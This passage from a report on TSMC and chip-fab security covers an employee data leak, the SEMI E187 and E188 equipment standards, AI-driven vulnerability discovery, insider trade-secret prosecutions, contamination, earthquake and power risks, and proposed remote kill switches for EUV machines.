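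Several other Taiwanese companies had reported breaches in the preceding weeks, at least two of them involving outside software or suppliers. According to 林, the e-commerce company 91APP may have exposed the orders of 4.79 million shoppers because of an unpatched flaw in a third-party tool. At Bank SinoPac, thieves moved NT$41.76 million out of 418 customers' accounts after a problem with the security settings of a supplier's transaction system. A deputy head of Taiwan's Administration for Cyber Security said that hackers using AI had recently hit more than ten companies and leaked about 8 million records (謝, 2026, *數發部：AI助駭客網攻 十多家企業共800萬筆個資外洩*), but he did not say whether the TSMC thieves had used AI.

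If investigators trace the leak to the provider, TSMC could still be liable. 林 explains that Taiwan's data protection law treats a contractor that handles personal data as part of the company that hired it. A company that breaks the law must pay compensation unless it can show it was not at fault. When victims cannot prove how much they lost, a court can award each of them NT$500 to NT$20,000. The total for one incident normally cannot exceed NT$200 million, which is less than a tenth of the loss TSMC recorded after the 2018 outbreak.

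The harm to employees could last much longer than any court case, because they cannot change their birth dates and can rarely change their identity numbers. 林 warns that fraudsters could pose as TSMC's human resources staff, or call an employee's emergency contact with a story about an accident.

The seller apparently found no buyer at first. On November 17, EconoTimes' *Hacker Claims to Release 260 Files of TSMC Employee Personal Data* (2026) relayed a report from BlockTempo, a cryptocurrency news site, that the seller had released 260 files for free, including photographs and identity documents. The seller had also raised the price to 5 bitcoin and announced a second release for the next day. The article included no confirmation from TSMC that the files were genuine, and the second release has not been publicly confirmed.

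## Protecting fabs since 2018: equipment standards, insiders and physical threats

### A common standard for new fab tools

After the 2018 outbreak, TSMC could strengthen its own firewalls but could not control how secure new fab tools were when they left their makers' plants. Each chipmaker gave its suppliers its own security rules. Ryan Bond, an Intel engineer, told LaPedus in 2020 that companies still had no common standard.

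TSMC proposed a cybersecurity standard for fab equipment in 2018 and set up a task force with SEMI. The work took more than three years, according to TSMC's *An Innovation Pioneer*. SEMI published the result, SEMI E187, in January 2022. It sets minimum security features for new tools. According to Amano's *SEMI Publishes First Cybersecurity Standards*, TSMC and Taiwan's Industrial Technology Research Institute led the group behind it. SEMI published a companion standard, SEMI E188, a month later. It covers how suppliers should keep malware out of a fab when they deliver, install, repair or update equipment. Intel and Cimetrix, a company that makes software for connecting fab tools, led that work.

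SEMI's standards are voluntary, so E187 had little force until customers insisted on it. *Fortifying the Future*, Chung's article on TSMC's efforts to get its suppliers to comply, reports that E187 became a requirement in procurement contracts in 2023. Customers still had to judge compliance largely from audits and suppliers' self-assessments.

The Ministry of Digital Affairs' *SEMI E187 Cybersecurity Specification for Fab Equipment Certification Scheme* (2026) introduced independent certification. Taiwan's government and SEMI issued it jointly on March 23. A toolmaker has an accredited laboratory in Taiwan test its equipment, then submits the test report to a separate certification body. That body reviews the report, inspects the laboratory or the toolmaker's premises if necessary, and issues the certificate. Nobody who has helped test a tool within the past year may decide on its certificate.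 The Taiwan Accreditation Foundation vets both the laboratories and the certification bodies.

Suppliers were soon advertising test results. In April, SGS's *Antaira Technologies is proud to announce it has completed the SEMI E187* (2026) reported that Antaira had passed tests by SGS, an inspection and testing company. Passing the tests is only the first step toward a certificate under the scheme.

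The text of Taiwan's cybersecurity scheme for chip suppliers does not oblige manufacturers to meet its standards. Toolmakers apply if they want a certificate, and the pressure to get one comes mainly from their customers. However, Taiwan's digital minister, Lin Yi-jing, said in TaiwanPlus' *Taiwan Sets New Cybersecurity Standards for Chip Suppliers* that "we require all manufacturers" in the chip supply chain to meet certain security standards.

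### Would E187 have stopped the 2018 outbreak?

The SEMI E187 standard has 12 core requirements, according to Padmanabhan in *New SEMI White Paper Offers Guidance on SEMI E187 Cybersecurity Standard Compliance*. They cover operating systems, network security, endpoint protection (the defenses on each computer) and security monitoring. In 2018, TSMC staff connected an infected new tool without scanning it, and the worm spread through an unpatched flaw to other tools and fabs.

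The operating-system rules would have made little difference. They are meant to keep toolmakers from shipping software that its developer no longer supports, but Microsoft still supported Windows 7 in August 2018.

Endpoint protection, which includes scanning for malware, would have helped most. PDF Solutions' *Introduction to SEMI E187* says suppliers must scan a tool and install security updates before delivery. WannaCry was 15 months old by the time of the TSMC outbreak, and an up-to-date scanner would very probably have recognized it. TSMC already required its own staff to scan new tools, so E187 would have added an earlier scan by the supplier. The worm would have got in only if both scans had failed or if the tool had been infected between them, for instance from an engineer's laptop.

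Network security could have stopped the spread, but only after many years. WannaCry spread through port 445, which the draft of E187 advised toolmakers to avoid, and closing that port would have kept the worm out. But the advice applied to new tools, and the machines that the new tool infected were already in the fab. E187 also makes the chipmaker responsible for the firewalls between fabs, and TSMC admitted that its own had been inadequate.

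Security monitoring in E187 means keeping logs, which might have shown engineers where the outbreak started. Logs do not block anything by themselves, and a worm can spread across a network faster than people can read them.

### Older tools, small suppliers and expiring certificates

E187 covers only computers that run Windows or Linux in new equipment. It leaves out devices on sensor networks and programmable logic controllers, the small industrial computers that operate valves and motors. A fab full of 15-year-old tools can therefore remain vulnerable for another decade even if it buys only compliant equipment.

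E188 fills part of this gap. Chung, of the security company TXOne, notes that it applies to controllers and existing tools as well as new equipment. According to SEMI, it sets rules for network access, removable media, upgrades and replacement hard disks. When a service engineer brings a new disk for an old tool, the supplier has to make sure the disk is free of malware. But E188 does not fix the old tool's flaws, so malware that arrives by another route can still exploit them.

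Chipmakers can put a separate device in front of an old tool to block traffic that would exploit a known flaw. Security companies call this virtual patching, because it protects the tool without altering its software. It works only against attacks that the device can recognize, and only if the traffic passes through the device. Terence Liu, chief executive of TXOne, told Manufacturing Dive that early efforts to protect TSMC's production systems included virtual patching and dividing up the network. Strict inspection of incoming equipment followed.

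The cost of compliance falls hardest on small toolmakers. In LaPedus's article, Chad Duffy of the Taiwanese security company CyCraft asked whether vendors could meet the operating-system rules. Mark Kahwati of Teradyne replied that many of his company's products already included much of what the drafts required. But Teradyne is a large company, and even Kahwati saw a problem in keeping operating systems secure for as long as the equipment lasts. LaPedus suggests that big chipmakers such as TSMC could help small suppliers pay for the work. SEMI has since published free guidance with examples of the documents a supplier needs, but suppliers still have to pay engineers to do the work.

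Each certificate is valid for three years, and the certification body has to check the equipment at least once in that period. It can extend a certificate once, after which the toolmaker must start a new application. A tool that works for 20 years could outlast several certificates.

The scheme also requires toolmakers to report every change to certified equipment. Read literally, this includes a Windows security patch. The certification body can approve a minor change without new tests, but a change to how a security feature works may require new laboratory tests. The rule prevents a toolmaker from quietly weakening a certified product, but it may also further delay patching, which was already slow.

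Fahad Golra of Agileo Automation, which makes software for fab tools, argues in SEMI's *From Static Compliance to Operational Proof* (2026) that a check at delivery is no longer enough because repairs, remote support sessions and upgrades can all open ports or add accounts. He wants tools to report their own state regularly, including open ports, active accounts and installed software. SEMI partly addressed this in October 2024 with another standard, E191, but its first version covers only basic facts such as the name and version of the operating system. Golra also noted in June 2026 that, from September 11, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act would require manufacturers to give an early warning of certain vulnerabilities and severe incidents within 24 hours.

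### AI that finds software flaws

A worm like WannaCry depends on someone finding a flaw and writing code to exploit it. In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that can do both without human help in every major operating system and browser. According to a PostQuantum.com analysis summarized by Quantum.Security, work that once took elite teams months and millions of dollars now takes hours and a few thousand dollars. PostQuantum.com also criticizes the response for concentrating on office and internet software and overlooking industrial control systems.

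Nozomi Networks' *AI Just Changed Vulnerability Discovery Forever* makes a similar point about industry, but stresses that the same ability helps defenders who get it early and know their own equipment. Nozomi sells security products for industrial sites, so it has a commercial interest in raising alarm. Its point about timing still matters for a fab, because old tools get fixes late or never.

AI probably makes less difference to the oldest tools than this suggests. A computer running an abandoned version of Windows already has many published flaws, so an attacker who reaches it can use one of those, as the 2018 worm did. AI could make more difference to toolmakers' own control programs, which few outsiders have examined, and to the firewalls and remote-access systems that protect old tools. Faster discovery of flaws would also give toolmakers more patches to test. Neither analysis deals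 with fabs specifically, so the size of the added risk is uncertain.

### Employees and spies

Equipment standards do not stop an employee from copying files that his job allows him to read. In April 2026 a Taiwanese court sentenced Chen Li-ming, a former TSMC engineer, to 10 years in prison for obtaining secrets about TSMC's 2-nanometer process. Chen had left TSMC's Fab 12 to work in marketing at the Taiwanese subsidiary of Tokyo Electron, a Japanese toolmaker. From mid-2023 to the first half of 2025, he repeatedly asked former colleagues for confidential material, according to the indictment as reported by the Taipei Times (2026). Prosecutors said that Tokyo Electron used the material to improve its etching tools and win orders for the 2-nanometer lines.

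The court sentenced three TSMC engineers and employees to between two and six years. It gave another Tokyo Electron employee a suspended sentence and the company a suspended fine of NT$150 million ($4.8 million). Prosecutors said Tokyo Electron had not done everything it could to prevent the breach and still had core TSMC technology in its cloud storage. The company said that neither the court nor its own investigation had found any organizational involvement, according to *Taiwan court sentences ex-Tokyo Electron staff to 10 years* (Lai and Chan, 2026). The judge said Chen had mainly wanted to improve his own performance at work. The prosecutors' and the company's positions are compatible, because a company can fail to supervise an employee without having told him to steal.

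Three months later, prosecutors indicted a former TSMC deputy manager, also surnamed Chen, over an alleged plan to take secrets to China (Hsieh and Kao, 2026, *Ex-TSMC manager indicted over alleged bid to leak secrets to China*). Prosecutors allege that a Hong Kong man named Ding Xiaohu, acting for a Chinese military department, recruited Chen through an intermediary. Between May 2023 and February 2024, the two allegedly planned a company in China that would analyze semiconductor materials. Chen allegedly copied 21 classified and general trade-secret documents and took them home to impress possible investors. Prosecutors want a seven-year sentence. They did not charge Ding because he had died.

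TSMC detected the copying in both cases. In the July case, prosecutors say, the company recovered all the copies before any technology changed hands, although a manager could still disclose remembered details. The 2-nanometer thefts went on for up to two years before TSMC filed a complaint. Taiwan's National Security Act, which has covered trade secrets in designated core technologies since 2022, allows heavy sentences, but only once a theft has been detected.

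Outside hackers have also sought the same information. In 2020 CyCraft described a campaign in which hackers broke into at least seven Taiwanese chip companies over the previous two years, looking for chip designs and source code. It linked the hackers to China partly because they kept Beijing working hours. The American security company Proofpoint reported in 2025 that three groups aligned with the Chinese state had sent deceptive emails to Taiwanese chip companies and their suppliers between March and June. One group posed as graduate students looking for jobs. It is not publicly known whether any of these emails worked.

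The value of a stolen document depends on what the recipient already knows. Tokyo Electron makes etching tools, so a few facts about TSMC's process could help it tune a product it already had. A newcomer would gain less. *ASML's Extreme Ultraviolet Lithography and the Limits of Reverse Engineering in China* (Gilli, Gilli and colleagues, 2026) argues that even owning a complete machine does not provide the experience, supplier relationships and maintenance skills needed to reproduce it. People can take some of that experience with them. According to prosecutors, the former deputy manager's "Blue Ocean Project" was a plan to recruit Taiwanese engineers.

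Gilli and colleagues apply their argument to ASML, the Dutch company that is the only maker of extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print the finest patterns on advanced chips, including AI chips. In June 2026, the US Commerce Department told ASML it suspected that one of the machines had reached China. ASML denied this, and no evidence has become public. A month later, a study by the Hague Centre for Strategic Studies rated the Dutch chip industry at very high risk of Chinese interference (James, 2026, *Dutch chip sector at very high risk of Chinese interference*).

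### Contamination, earthquakes and power cuts

The costliest disruptions for which TSMC has published figures did not involve hackers. In January 2019 a supplier delivered photoresist with a badly prepared component, which left foreign material in the coating. TSMC discovered the fault only when yields fell, after it had used the chemical on wafers. It told investors to expect about $550 million less revenue that quarter, more than twice its first and highest estimate for the 2018 virus. As in 2018, the problem came from something TSMC had bought, and the company did not detect it on arrival.

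An earthquake in southern Taiwan in January 2025 cost TSMC more in money but less in proportion to its size.

| Event | Loss reported by TSMC | Share of that quarter's revenue |
|---|---|---|
| WannaCry variant, August 2018 | NT$2.6 billion | 1.0% |
| Contaminated photoresist, January 2019 | NT$3.4 billion (preliminary figure NT$6.1 billion) | 1.6% (2.8%) |
| Earthquake, January 2025 | About NT$5.3 billion after insurance | 0.6% |

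Malware is not necessarily the smaller danger, despite these figures. The worm at TSMC spread by accident and apparently encrypted nothing. An attacker who wanted to do damage could alter recipes slightly and ruin wafers for weeks before anyone noticed, as the bad photoresist did. Earthquakes, by contrast, are certain to recur in Taiwan, and engineers can prepare for them by bracing tools and practicing restarts.

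Power failures can do harm within a fraction of a second. Another SEMI standard, F47, requires fab tools to keep running when the voltage falls by half for a fifth of a second. It does not cover outages like the one in April 2021, when construction work cut an underground cable in Tainan and blacked out part of TSMC's Fab 14 for several hours. Generators can keep safety systems going, but few fabs could run full production on them.

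A Chinese blockade would be much worse, because it could stop the fabs without damaging them. Taiwan imports more than nine-tenths of its energy. In 2025, liquefied natural gas generated nearly half its electricity, and its stocks of the gas would have lasted about two weeks at most.

### Disabling fab tools in a war

In May 2024 Bloomberg reported, citing only anonymous sources, that ASML and TSMC had ways to disable EUV machines if China invaded Taiwan. ASML had assured the Dutch government that it could shut the machines off remotely, according to the Taipei Times (2024). The sources said ASML could force a shutdown through its regular servicing and software updates. Both companies declined to comment.

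Supporters see the switch as a deterrent, because an invader who expects to capture disabled machines has less reason to invade. Mark Liu, then TSMC's chairman, had made a similar argument in a 2022 interview with CNN, saying that "nobody can control TSMC by force." He based his argument not on a switch but on the fabs' need for constant contact with suppliers in Europe, Japan and the United States, which a war would cut off.

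That dependence is also a reason to doubt that a switch adds much. Richard Gordon, a former Gartner analyst, asked in The Register's *ASML could brick Taiwan's chipmaking machines in case of uninvited guests* (2024) why anyone would bother to disable machines that would soon fail without ASML's support. A switch would stop production sooner, perhaps by weeks, but it would not stop engineers from taking the machines apart. Gordon said this was why people also talked about booby-trapping them. A 2022 US Army War College paper went further and proposed that Taiwan plan to destroy its chip industry if China invaded. Any of these threats would deter China only if capturing the fabs were an important reason for the invasion, and they may not change its decision if its aim is to control the island itself.

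A remote shut-off is also a target for attackers. Savio Sciancalepore, who studies the security of connected devices at Eindhoven University of Technology, points out in Cursor's *Kill switches* that the access a manufacturer uses to repair a product can also disable it. His point was about connected devices in general, but it also applies to lithography. A hacker or a spy inside ASML who gained control of the shutdown process could stop machines in several countries at once. Gilli and colleagues say that no alternative exists for chips of the 5-nanometer generation and below, so TSMC could not move that work to other equipment.

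ASML has not confirmed that such a system exists or said how it would protect one. ASML could require someone at the fab to approve every shutdown, which would make a remote attack much harder. In an invasion, though, that person might be under guard or might refuse.
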